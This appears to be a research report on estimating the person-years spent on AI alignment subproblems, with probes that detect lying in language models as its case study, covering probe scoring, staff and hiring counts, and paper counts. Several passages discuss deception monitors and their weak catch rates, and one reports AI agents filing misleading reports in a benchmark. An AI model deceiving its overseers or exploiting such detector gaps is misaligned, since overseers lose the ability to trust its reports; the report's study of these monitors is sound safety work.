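# Estimating the research labor spent on alignment subproblems, and what it predicts

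## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the branch of AI research aimed at making AI systems act as their developers intend. It includes dozens of narrower problems, and people who fund, plan or join this work often want to know how much labor has already gone into one of them. They usually measure that labor in person-years, where one person-year is the work one full-time researcher does in a year. Such a figure helps describe the state of a field. Some people also use it to guess when a problem will be solved, though it is less suited to that.

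Dishonesty in language models, the AI systems that read and write text, is a useful test case. Researchers train probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is lying. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Lie and deception detectors*, an entry in a yearly survey of the field, estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work on lie detectors of all kinds, including probes. The survey covers roughly the twelve months to the end of November 2025, so the estimate amounts to 10 to 50 person-years of work. Even if that is right, it isn't enough to predict when, if ever, a company could rely on such a detector to check a model before release. Most of the difficulty lies in working out the steps that connect the amount of labor to a date.

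### Who wants the number

Funders want such estimates because they choose between problems. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants from the grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, describes 21 research areas in technical AI safety. A star marks the funder's favorites and a dagger marks topics that face a high bar. "Activation monitoring", which covers probes, has neither. The guide argues that an accurate lie detector would also expose many other kinds of bad action, but it notes that, as far as the funder knew in 2025, activation monitoring had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight. A grantmaker who holds both views would like to know whether five or fifty more person-years of research would change the second.

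People choosing a career can use the count to compare problems. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, multiplies three terms: how much good solving the problem would do, what fraction of the remaining problem a doubling of effort would solve, and how neglected the problem is now. On the neglectedness scale, a problem with 10 full-time staff scores 10 and a problem with 100 scores 8, and every two points stand for a factor of ten. The estimate of 10 to 50 people on lie detectors therefore covers scores from 10 down to about 8.6. Other things equal, the width of that estimate alone makes a fivefold difference in the value of one more researcher.

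Forecasters ask whether safety research will be ready in time, and that question has become pressing. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described a race between interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and the models' growing intelligence. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, but worried that extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of AI companies, said that society may need the option to buy time to strengthen oversight, among other things. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei was arguing for slower progress in capabilities because an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. How much time to buy depends on how much progress a year of research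 brings, so anyone who names a number of years is at least implicitly estimating that progress.

### What a probe does

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running sum called the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on software for running probes in live systems, describes this sum as the standard place to probe.

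A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The probe flags the text if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, a toy model might have three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and a probe with weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so with a threshold of 1, the probe flags this token as dishonest.

Researchers collect text that they have labelled honest or dishonest, run it through the model, and record the activations. A standard statistical procedure then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The model itself does not change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probing started as a diagnostic for finding out what information a model's internal states hold and where. Probes were later used as safety monitors, and part of their appeal is that they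 add only a little arithmetic to activations the model has already computed.

Researchers disagree about whether a weighted sum can detect dishonesty in general. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026), an AI safety nonprofit, gives an argument that it can. A model that lies only when it is unlikely to be caught, and keeps its lies consistent, probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. A probe could then find that representation. The team concedes that a linear probe can extract only what the model represents linearly, and that training may pick out the wrong feature and produce a probe that fails on new material.

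Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three Google DeepMind researchers, are more doubtful in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A probe generalizes only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives, and they regard whether this happens as an open empirical question. They expect each simple, reflexive kind of deception to use a separate mechanism. This disagreement matters for any forecast because a modest amount of labor might find a common signal if one exists, but a great deal could go into linear probes that cannot work if there is none.

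### How to score a probe

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Google's developer documentation gives the example of a spam filter. A filter with an AUROC of 1 always rates a random spam email as more likely to be spam than a random legitimate one, while a filter with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than a coin flip.

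Suppose a probe scores three dishonest answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest answers at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each dishonest answer with each honest one gives twelve pairs. The dishonest answer scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

Using the probe, though, requires setting a threshold. At 0.6, this probe catches two of the three lies and wrongly flags one in four honest answers. The share of honest answers wrongly flagged, here 25%, is the false positive rate. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers it to zero, but the probe then catches only one lie.

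A high AUROC can go together with a poor catch at a tolerable false positive rate. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures that made a false report tempting. An AI judge compared the agents' reports with the record of what they had done and labelled the misleading ones. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through a second, openly available model and trained probes on its activations. They report an AUROC of 0.979, which sounds close to perfect. With a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 18.9% of the deceptive cases, and at 2% it caught 56.8%. (The activations belonged to a model rereading the transcripts, so the result bears only indirectly on what goes on inside an agent while it deceives.)

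Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high. If a model gives a million answers a day and lies in one of every thousand, a probe with that rate that catches 18.9% of lies would flag 189 lies and 9,990 honest answers each day. Only about one alarm in 54 would be correct. A developer who wanted to rely on the detector would care far more about this ratio than about the AUROC.

### From labor to a date

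Estimating a date from person-years takes five steps: drawing a boundary around the subproblem, counting the labor inside it, measuring progress, modeling how labor relates to progress, and making a forecast. An error in any step carries through to the date.

The boundary can be drawn wrongly because neighboring topics overlap. The same survey has one entry on lie detectors and another on tests of deceptive behavior, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *AI deception evals*, with an estimated 30 to 80 full-time researchers. Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors, appears in both. A third entry, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), covers probes that target many kinds of safety problems. The labor on "detecting dishonesty" could be 10 people or more than 100, depending on where the boundary is drawn, and adding the entries together would count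 some people twice. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* calls the relation between research agendas, papers and organizations "messy" and treats its categories as specific to the year. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours warn that anyone with a motive could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They contrast a stick insect, whose body fools predators without any intention, with a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Lying, by contrast, is saying something one believes to be false, for whatever reason. Honesty monitoring is meant to detect lying by checking, during tests or use, whether a model is saying what it internally represents as false. A detector might do well on strategic deception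 and badly on lying, or the reverse, and the survey's figure of 10 to 50 people covers work on both.

Counts of research labor are inaccurate when evidence is limited or when useful work happens under another name. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reports that the survey's team spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, which excludes unpublished work at AI companies. Indirect work is even harder to count. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where most progress has probably come from general biomedical research and little from the few people who work specifically on ageing. Similarly, much of the work that makes honesty probes possible may come from people who wouldn't say they work on lie detection.

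The score on the progress measure may rise without any improvement in the ability that matters. Researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to test a deception detector, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them. A model told to play a liar may be following a script without intending to deceive anyone, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so that its "lie" is sincere. About 25 researchers met in San Francisco in February 2026 to work out standards for this research. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports near-unanimous support for requiring every serious paper to explain how it established whether the model was really lying. The attendees also wanted papers to specify exactly what the method detects and to test it on material unlike its training data.

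The model linking labor to progress usually assumes diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of total effort produces roughly the same amount of progress, and going from 50 to 100 person-years helps as much as going from 100 to 200. This can fail when progress is limited by something other than the labor being counted. If Smith and colleagues are right that the lack of good test cases is the main bottleneck, doubling the number of people who train probes may produce very little progress. The career framework also gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction in it. That is reasonable for someone choosing where to work, but a forecast has to separate the two, because the certain reduction implies steady improvement while the 10% chance implies a long period without progress and a small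 chance of sudden success.

A forecast can also be too vague to check. In his 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems", but he did not define "reliably" or "most" numerically. A checkable version would include a target, such as catching 90% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% on a particular set of tests, and the probability of reaching it by each date. A problem is tractable if the field can reach such a target with the effort it can expect to supply, so the term makes sense only once a target is set.

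### Units of labor

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for measuring research and development, defines both headcount and full-time equivalent (FTE). Headcount is the number of people, while one FTE is the labor of one person working full time, so two half-time researchers make a headcount of two and one FTE. The two numbers can differ widely in a small field with many students and part-time contributors.

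A second distinction concerns time. The labor flow is the number of FTEs at work now. The labor stock is all the person-years that researchers have spent on the problem so far. An invented subproblem might grow like this:

| Year | Full-time people | Half-time people | Headcount | Flow (FTE) | Stock at year's end (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
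| 3 | 14 | 12 | 26 | 20 | 34 |

The statements "26 people work on this" and "34 person-years have gone into it" are both true of the same field but give different impressions of it. If progress depends on doublings of the stock of person-years, the flow of labor determines how long the next doubling takes. At a steady 20 FTEs, the field would take 1.7 years to add another 34 person-years. A second field with the same stock, built up by 4 FTEs over 8.5 years, would take another 8.5 years at that rate.

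The survey's figure of 10 to 50 FTEs on lie detectors is a flow. The stock is larger than one year's labor, because published research on probing language models for falsehood goes back at least to 2023. How much larger it is depends on how many people did this work before the period the survey covers.

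## Counting researchers from staff lists and hiring

The figure of 10 to 50 researchers on lie detectors comes from a survey that includes a guess at how many people worked on each research topic. Another way to count is to start from organizations, whose staff are easier to see. Stephen McAleese did this in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong in which he tried to list everyone who works full-time on technical AI safety.

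### McAleese's count

McAleese listed 70 organizations with the year each began and, for three, the year it closed. They include companies, nonprofits, a government institute, university groups and a few individuals. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of full-time equivalents. He gave each organization one category, such as interpretability, evaluations or "LLM safety" (for large language models). He then counted the organizations active in each year since 2010 and fitted an exponential curve to the totals.

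The first version of the post gave 620 active technical FTEs in 2025, and corrections lowered this to 604. The curve grows by 21% a year, which doubles the field about every 3.6 years. A separate list of organizations in policy, governance and advocacy adds about 500 FTEs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, but shows no calculation.

McAleese's similar count three years earlier, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), found about 300 technical researchers. Other estimates from around that time ranged from about 100 to 300. 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people in total were working on existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. The curve in the 2022 post implied 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the later count.

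That looks like a decent forecast, but it is a weak test, because the same person made both counts and searched harder the second time. The 2022 post listed about 20 technical organizations. In the 2025 table, 39 have founding dates of 2022 or earlier, so the first list probably missed around half of them. (Some of their staff may have been in a catch-all group of about 80 people that the 2022 post added at the end.)

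McAleese does not seem to have published a count for 2026. Extending the curve by one year would give about 730 FTEs, but that figure depends on past values that McAleese had to estimate. Without staff numbers for earlier years, McAleese assumed in the 2025 post that every organization has always had its present size. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore contributes 30 safety researchers from that year on. One commenter who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this research then, while the graph shows about 50. McAleese agreed that the graph was too high.

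Under this assumption the total rises only when a new organization appears, so the hiring that Anthropic has done since 2021 has no effect on the trend. Adding up the corrected table by founding date gives the following totals:

| Year | FTEs at organizations founded that year | FTEs at organizations that closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 122 | 0 | 386 |
| 2023 | 136 | 0 | 522 |
| 2024 | 83 | 25 | 580 |
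| 2025 | 24 | 0 | 604 |

Growth falls from 35% in 2023 to 4% in 2025. A commenter thought the end of the graph looked more like an S-curve than an exponential, and McAleese replied that it was only September, so organizations founded later in 2025 were missing. That is a fair answer, and very young organizations are also hard to find. But a table of founding dates mostly measures how often people start organizations. If most hiring now happens at existing organizations, the table is weak evidence about whether the field is still growing by 21% a year.

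The assumption about past staff sizes matters even more for the stock of person-years. The 2022 post assumed that each organization's staff had grown in a straight line since its founding. For the 2025 table, the constant-size rule gives a stock of about 3,300 person-years for 2010 through 2025, and the straight-line rule gives about 1,900. Neither rule is right for every organization. McAleese noted that a straight line fits badly when a group grows quickly and then levels off.

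A commenter noticed that the 2022 post showed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 post showed more than 100. The commenter argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been there for years, the current count is probably missing people too, and the true number could be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that the new list was longer and that the rule for past years had changed. For 2016, at least, the change of rule explains nearly all of the increase. The new table gives 108 FTEs with constant sizes but only about 34 with straight-line growth. The current count may well be too low by the amount the commenter suggested, but the revised 2016 figure is poor evidence for that.

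### Why the table cannot count a subproblem

Each organization has a single category, so all its staff count toward one subject. Anthropic's 40 FTEs all count as interpretability, whatever they work on, and make up a third of the 122 FTEs in that category. If half of them worked on something else, the interpretability total would shrink by about a sixth.

The table is even less useful for estimating the labor on honesty probes. It puts the Google DeepMind researchers who wrote about the difficulty of evaluating deception detectors under "Misc technical AI safety research", along with FAR.AI, which has a team on deception. It counts the UK AI Security Institute's 50 FTEs under evaluations, although Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists some of the institute's work under lie detection. The table doesn't show how many of these people train probes, and its interpretability total can't serve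 as an upper limit because it leaves all of them out.

Small errors also matter more at this scale. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appeared twice in the original table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese said this was a mistake, and the corrected table has one row of 30. An error of 10 or 20 FTEs barely changes a total of 600, but it is at least as large as the low estimate for everyone in the world who works on lie detectors, which is 10.

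Several commenters doubted the figures of 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people by then. McAleese answered that the count covers teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and relies partly on the companies' published agendas and papers. He conceded that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, and could together add a good deal of labor.

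The count's biggest gap is probably researchers outside the listed organizations. A commenter who does technical safety research at a university objected that the post really measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Some academics work on safety more or less full-time without using the label, and the count misses them. McAleese agreed that the staff of safety organizations were only a proxy for the field.

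The 2022 count partly accounted for such people. McAleese first added authors from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, but a commenter pointed out that most of its leading authors already worked at listed organizations. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there over about six months and found roughly 80 people who didn't belong in any other row. These independent researchers, academics and participants in training programs made up more than a quarter of the technical total. The 2025 table has no such group, only a couple of individuals counted as one FTE each.

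Staff lists can also overcount. In 2022 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has broad research interests, had 21 fellows on its staff page. Many of them worked mainly elsewhere, and McAleese settled on 4 safety researchers after a commenter objected. The 2025 list of non-technical organizations gives 25 for the same center, but someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of that number was relevant to governing advanced AI.

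### Estimates by research topic

Arb Research, which produced the survey cited at the start, avoids the problem of single categories by estimating labor for each research agenda directly. Four of its roughly 70 agendas are relevant to honesty monitoring. The largest, *Monitoring concepts* in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, covers attempts to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to ideas such as refusal, deception or planning.

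| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Shared with the lie-detector entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | |
| Monitoring concepts | 50–100 | Three works and one named researcher |
| AI deception evals | 30–80 | One work, Liars' Bench |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | Two named researchers |
| Simple sum | 120–290 | |

The sum is too high because, as the survey's methodology states openly, people and work can appear in more than one entry.

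Of the 11 works listed under "Monitoring concepts", three appear from their titles to deal with deception or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and all three are also in the lie-detector entry. The other eight concern refusal, persuasion, reward models and other matters. As far as the published work shows, the figure of 10 to 50 already covers this agenda's work on dishonesty, so adding another 50 to 100 people would mostly add labor on something else.

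Apart from Liars' Bench, most works in the entry on deception evaluations put models in situations where they might deceive, or measure how often models deceive. One is a study of automated phishing emails. Much of this research involves no detector.

The overlap with pragmatic interpretability is in people. Both entries name Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Sam Marks, and Nanda is also listed under "Monitoring concepts". The same entry names Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Neither is likely to work full-time on probes, so the lists of names are a poor guide to FTEs.

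In principle, one can add FTEs across agendas if the estimates divide each person's time. Someone who spends half the year on probes and half on deception tests should add 0.5 to each entry. If both entries count the whole person, one person's work counts as two FTEs. Dividing people's time does not help with a project like Liars' Bench, because all the labor on it belongs under both headings. The survey does not explain how it handled either case.

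The ranges therefore set only loose limits on the combined labor in the four agendas. The total could be as low as 50 FTEs if the three smaller agendas lay wholly inside "Monitoring concepts" and every low estimate were right, and it could reach 290 only if nothing overlapped. The lists of works rule out both extremes. Even an exact total would cover far more than honesty probes. The lie-detector entry alone is also too broad, because it includes "black-box" methods, which use only what a model writes, not its activations.

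The survey's largest estimate appears to use a different definition from McAleese's total for the entire technical field. The survey puts "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimizing its outputs, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", or over 80% of that total. If the definitions matched, only about 100 people would remain for every other agenda, and "Monitoring concepts" could account for all of them. The survey also locates most iterative alignment in the post-training teams of companies like Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, but McAleese's table has only 90 FTEs at those four companies combined.

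The two sources must therefore define safety work differently. Post-training teams make a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and the same work makes it a better product. The survey includes these teams, but McAleese counted groups devoted to advancing safety research, which mostly excluded them.

MATS, a fellowship program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that leading AI companies also treat safety research and implementation as separate jobs. Researchers test new ideas, while implementation staff build them into production models without making the models worse at, for example, coding or getting facts right. A field total without implementation staff is around 600, and one that includes them is probably above 1,000. Either total can be reasonable, depending on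 the question. Building an honesty probe that a company could rely on would take both kinds of labor, so a count of researchers alone leaves out part of the labor needed.

Totals from different sources can also agree by accident. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* gives 1,250 safety researchers worldwide in 2025. Adding the survey's 500 people in iterative alignment to McAleese's technical count gives a similar total. McAleese's own total of 1,100 is also close, but it adds policy and advocacy staff to the technical count instead.

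### Job postings

Job postings can reveal growth before new hires appear on staff pages. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers the AI safety and security jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Of these, 1,571 were tagged "research", which is more than 500 a year. By comparison, McAleese's curve rises by only about 105 technical FTEs in its latest year.

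Much of that difference has ordinary explanations. The board also listed policy as a required skill for 414 of the research jobs, so many of those were probably not technical. Some vacancies replace people who left, and some employers post the same job twice. Still, excluding the jobs that involve policy leaves about 385 research jobs a year. Since McAleese's method cannot detect hiring at existing organizations, the vacancies are at least some evidence that the field is growing faster than the recent totals in the table suggest.

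Vacancies don't turn into staff at a fixed rate. The UK AI Security Institute had 215 postings in the three years, and McAleese gives it 75 FTEs across the technical and non-technical lists. Anthropic had 253 postings and has 40 FTEs in the technical list. Part of the reason is the kind of work advertised, since 45.5% of Anthropic's postings asked for information security skills and only 39.1% for research skills. One posting can also lead to several hires, and many jobs, especially senior ones, are never advertised on a public job board.

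80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. That 67% rise is an unreliable measure of growth because the organization also became better at finding jobs to list. The two averages also don't show that the monthly number climbed during 2023 and then leveled off in 2024.

A more basic limitation of the postings data is that its tags describe skills, such as research or software engineering, rather than subproblems. A job training deception probes would have the same tags as a job testing whether models can help with hacking. Reading all the research postings in full and sorting them by topic would give an early sign of where employers want to add labor, since new hires start some time after the posting and any published results come later still.

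### Team sizes at AI companies

A figure from someone inside a company is better evidence than a guess from its website, but it goes out of date quickly, because a team can double in size between two editions of a count. In the comments on the 2022 count, a reader reported that Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, had said the team had about 20 people. The post had listed 10 for OpenAI as a whole. The reader thought an earlier alignment team had only 5 to 10 members, so both numbers could have been right for their dates.

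These figures are also rarely broken down by topic. If Google DeepMind does have more than 40 safety researchers, McAleese's figure of 30 needs correcting, but the number working on detecting deception could still be three or fifteen.

### Training cohorts

Fellowship programs sort people by research area. For its winter 2024–25 program, MATS accepted 77 scholars: 24 in oversight and control, 18 in interpretability, 17 in evaluations, 10 in the theory of agents and 8 in governance. The main research phase lasted ten weeks, so the interpretability group supplied about 3.5 person-years of labor, not counting extensions, and adding 18 full-time researchers to the field's total would overstate its contribution.

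These shares do not fairly represent what researchers work on, because MATS chooses them. Interpretability researchers were 28% of that winter's mentor applicants and 18% of those accepted. Twelve outside advisors rated the applicants, and MATS then made some choices to keep a range of research areas. MATS says it deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability research.

One winter earlier, 52% of the presentations by MATS scholars had featured interpretability. The two percentages measure slightly different things, since a scholar can give a talk that features interpretability without belonging to an interpretability group. At least part of the drop was a decision by one program, so the cohorts alone don't show that interest in the subject fell sharply across the field.

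The program has grown since then. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026), an analysis of applications to that cohort, groups most of its empirical mentoring streams by subject: 8 in interpretability, 11 in tests of dangerous capabilities and 13 in control and oversight, with one stream in two of the groups. The analysis leaves out Nanda's stream, which selects its fellows separately. Nanda is one of the people the Arb survey names most often in connection with lie detection. The groups are also too broad for counting the researchers on a single subproblem, because a fellow who trains deception probes could be in interpretability or in control and oversight, depending on the mentor.

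It also takes time for fellows to become full-time researchers, and some never do. According to MATS, 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The interviews from late 2025 suggest that the obstacle is often that organizations have too few senior people to train newcomers. They therefore look for candidates who can work with little guidance, and the interviewees said that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can. AI companies fill most implementation jobs from their own engineering staff, so few of those jobs are open to fellows.

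A large cohort in 2026 therefore only roughly indicates how much labor the field will have in 2027. It is better evidence of what experienced researchers were willing to supervise, which may show up in staff lists a year or more later. Adding fellows to the staff counts would also create new duplicates. Many mentors already appear in their employers' rows, McAleese lists 20 FTEs for MATS separately, and a fellow hired in the autumn would appear both in the summer cohort and on the new employer's team page.

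## Counting papers and converting them to labor

Staff lists rarely reveal who works on a single subproblem, but every published paper has a topic and a list of authors. To count labor through papers, an analyst chooses a body of literature, picks out the papers on the subproblem, counts their authors and multiplies by an assumed amount of time:

person-years = author slots × share of a year per slot

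An author slot is one name on one paper, so a paper with four authors has four slots, and someone who appears on two papers fills two. Another option is to count each person once and multiply by the share of the year that person gave to the whole subproblem. Under fractional counting, each of four authors gets a quarter of a paper. That helps when dividing credit among people or institutions, but over a whole subproblem the fractions add up to the number of papers, so the multiplier becomes person-years per paper.

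With the right multiplier, all three methods give the same total. Authors don't usually publish timesheets, though, so the multiplier is normally a guess.

### Choosing the literature

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They left out preprints, which authors post online before or without peer review, partly to avoid counting the same work twice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers because recent safety work often skips traditional peer review. Their collection has 1,780 safety papers.

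A search limited to conferences would miss a lot of the work on honesty probes. The lie-detector entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety survey lists nine distinct outputs, and at least three are evidently forum posts, since some of their authors are listed under usernames. Searching the websites of chosen laboratories would miss anyone whose laboratory is not on the list.

### Sorting papers by subject

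Keywords are the easiest way to find relevant papers. Roytburg and Miller wrote a list of 114 safety terms, including "honesty" and "sandbagging" but also "testing" and "validation". They tested the terms on 225 papers they had labelled by hand and caught 90.7% of the safety papers, with a false positive rate of 41.3%.

That error rate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary papers. Only 11.6% of the full collection of 102,329 papers matched any safety or ethics keyword. A third of the test papers were about AI ethics, which shares much of its vocabulary with safety, and they may have caused many of the false alarms. Still, when Roytburg and Miller used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 matches, it rejected 46%. Its decisions agreed well with those of two human annotators (0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the model was applied only to papers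 that had matched a keyword, so it could not recover those the keywords had missed.

Large research databases come with subject labels, or "concepts", so an analyst doesn't have to build a classifier. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes scores for more than 1,100 fields of study across over 260 million publications. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, also tags papers as AI safety, and its *Documentation* explains how to attach these tags to records in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. ETO says its staff labelled a sample of articles, then chose automatic labelling rules, many of them based on keywords, that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they marked as relevant. ETO trained the final classifier on the rules' labels. These labels don't help much with counting papers on probes, because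 the tag covers all of AI safety.

Sorting papers by conference is coarser still. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) assigned 106,622 papers to five subfields by where they appeared, so a paper on honesty probes would count as machine learning at one conference and as language processing at another.

Citation clusters are groups of papers that cite each other or share many references. In principle they can follow a line of research even when its vocabulary changes. Roytburg and Miller avoided citations as a measure of collaboration because they found them noisy. A subproblem with nine outputs in a year also has few citation links. Papers can also be clustered by similar wording. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did this to explore their collection, but then developed the detailed categories by hand. The Shallow Review team also tried automated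 clustering and concluded that it "wasn't very good". They had a language model filter and sort more than 3,000 links, found that it systematically left things out, and reclassified the remaining links by hand.

Reading the candidate papers is probably the best method for a subproblem as small as honesty probes. A language model can narrow thousands of papers to a few hundred, and a person who knows the subject can go through those in a few days.

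### From 34 safety papers to 1,282

The most detailed recent count of safety papers relies on language models at both stages. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The conferences span machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). The study's main argument is that safety research neglects harm to Black communities, but its counts are useful for other purposes.

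A DeepSeek model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was instructed to keep unclear cases as safety or ethics. This left 3,172 safety candidates. A second DeepSeek model then scored how central safety was to each candidate and dropped those where safety was a side issue, which left 2,182.

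The definition of safety is narrow and covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Work on making an image classifier robust counts as reliability.

By this count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number of safety papers grew 38-fold, but their share grew only about 13-fold because the conferences themselves almost tripled in size.

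The study tested the labels by running Gemma, a model from another family, on samples of the papers. Gemma and the original model agreed on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper at the first stage and 85% at the second. Most candidates passed the second stage, so much of the agreement there could have come from chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 at the first stage and 0.46 at the second. One of the two human authors reviewed 34 second-stage disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. The final counts are somewhat uncertain, but mistakes of this size could not produce a 38-fold rise.

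The choice of definition has a much bigger effect. Silva matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. The first-stage model had classified only 27.3% of them as safety, with 31% under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning, and most of the rest under ethics. Both teams' filters did well on their own checks, but they used different definitions of safety.

ETO's definition is even broader, covering bias, explainability, robustness and most other research on making AI systems work as intended without side effects. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024 and gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Silva's figures add up to 900 for 2020 to 2024. Some of that gap is due to ETO's much larger collection of literature, but multiplying both counts by the same amount of labor per paper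 would give estimates of the "safety" field that differ by a factor of about 60.

Silva's count also divides safety papers into categories. The one closest to honesty monitoring, "scheming and deception", has 14 papers in six years. A paper that trains probes to detect lying could easily have "interpretability" as its main category, which has 761. The count also excludes workshops, preprints and benchmark tracks. So 14 is a poor estimate of the number of honesty papers, and the true number could be higher.

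### Do more papers mean more people?

If the number of papers on a subproblem doubles, there could be twice as many researchers, or the same researchers could be publishing twice as much. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities for computer science, mainly using data from arXiv, where most computer scientists post preprints. Under fractional counting, the number of papers equals the number of authors times the average output per author, so growth in papers can be split into growth in authors and growth in output per author.

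Growth in the number of authors accounted for 106% of the growth in papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, measured in logarithms. The figure exceeds 100% because fractional output per author fell from 0.58 to 0.50 papers a year. From 2022 to 2025, when AI writing tools spread quickly, growth in the number of authors still accounted for 98.9%. If each paper counts only for its first author, the share is 91.1%.

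This makes paper counts useful for tracking growth. When the number of papers on a subproblem triples, it is reasonable to guess that the number of people publishing on it has roughly tripled too, although a small subproblem could differ from the average for a whole discipline.

About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. From 2010 to 2023, the number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold, while formal publications in DBLP, a bibliography of the field, only doubled. Some of the apparent growth in authors therefore came from existing researchers who started posting preprints.

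Assigning a fixed amount of labor to each author slot also makes labor per person appear to grow over time. Average team size rose from 2.64 to 4.75 authors, and the average author went from 1.54 papers a year to 2.36. At a quarter of a year per slot, the average author would have supplied 0.39 years of labor annually in the early period and 0.59 in the later one. This 53% increase per person comes entirely from longer author lists and more shared papers. An analyst who uses slots to estimate the stock of person-years should therefore assign more time to earlier slots than to recent ones.

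Counting unique authors can also mislead. The 6,442 safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's dataset had 20,690 authors, 78% of whom appeared only once. Treating each of them as a full-time safety or ethics researcher would greatly overstate the labor.

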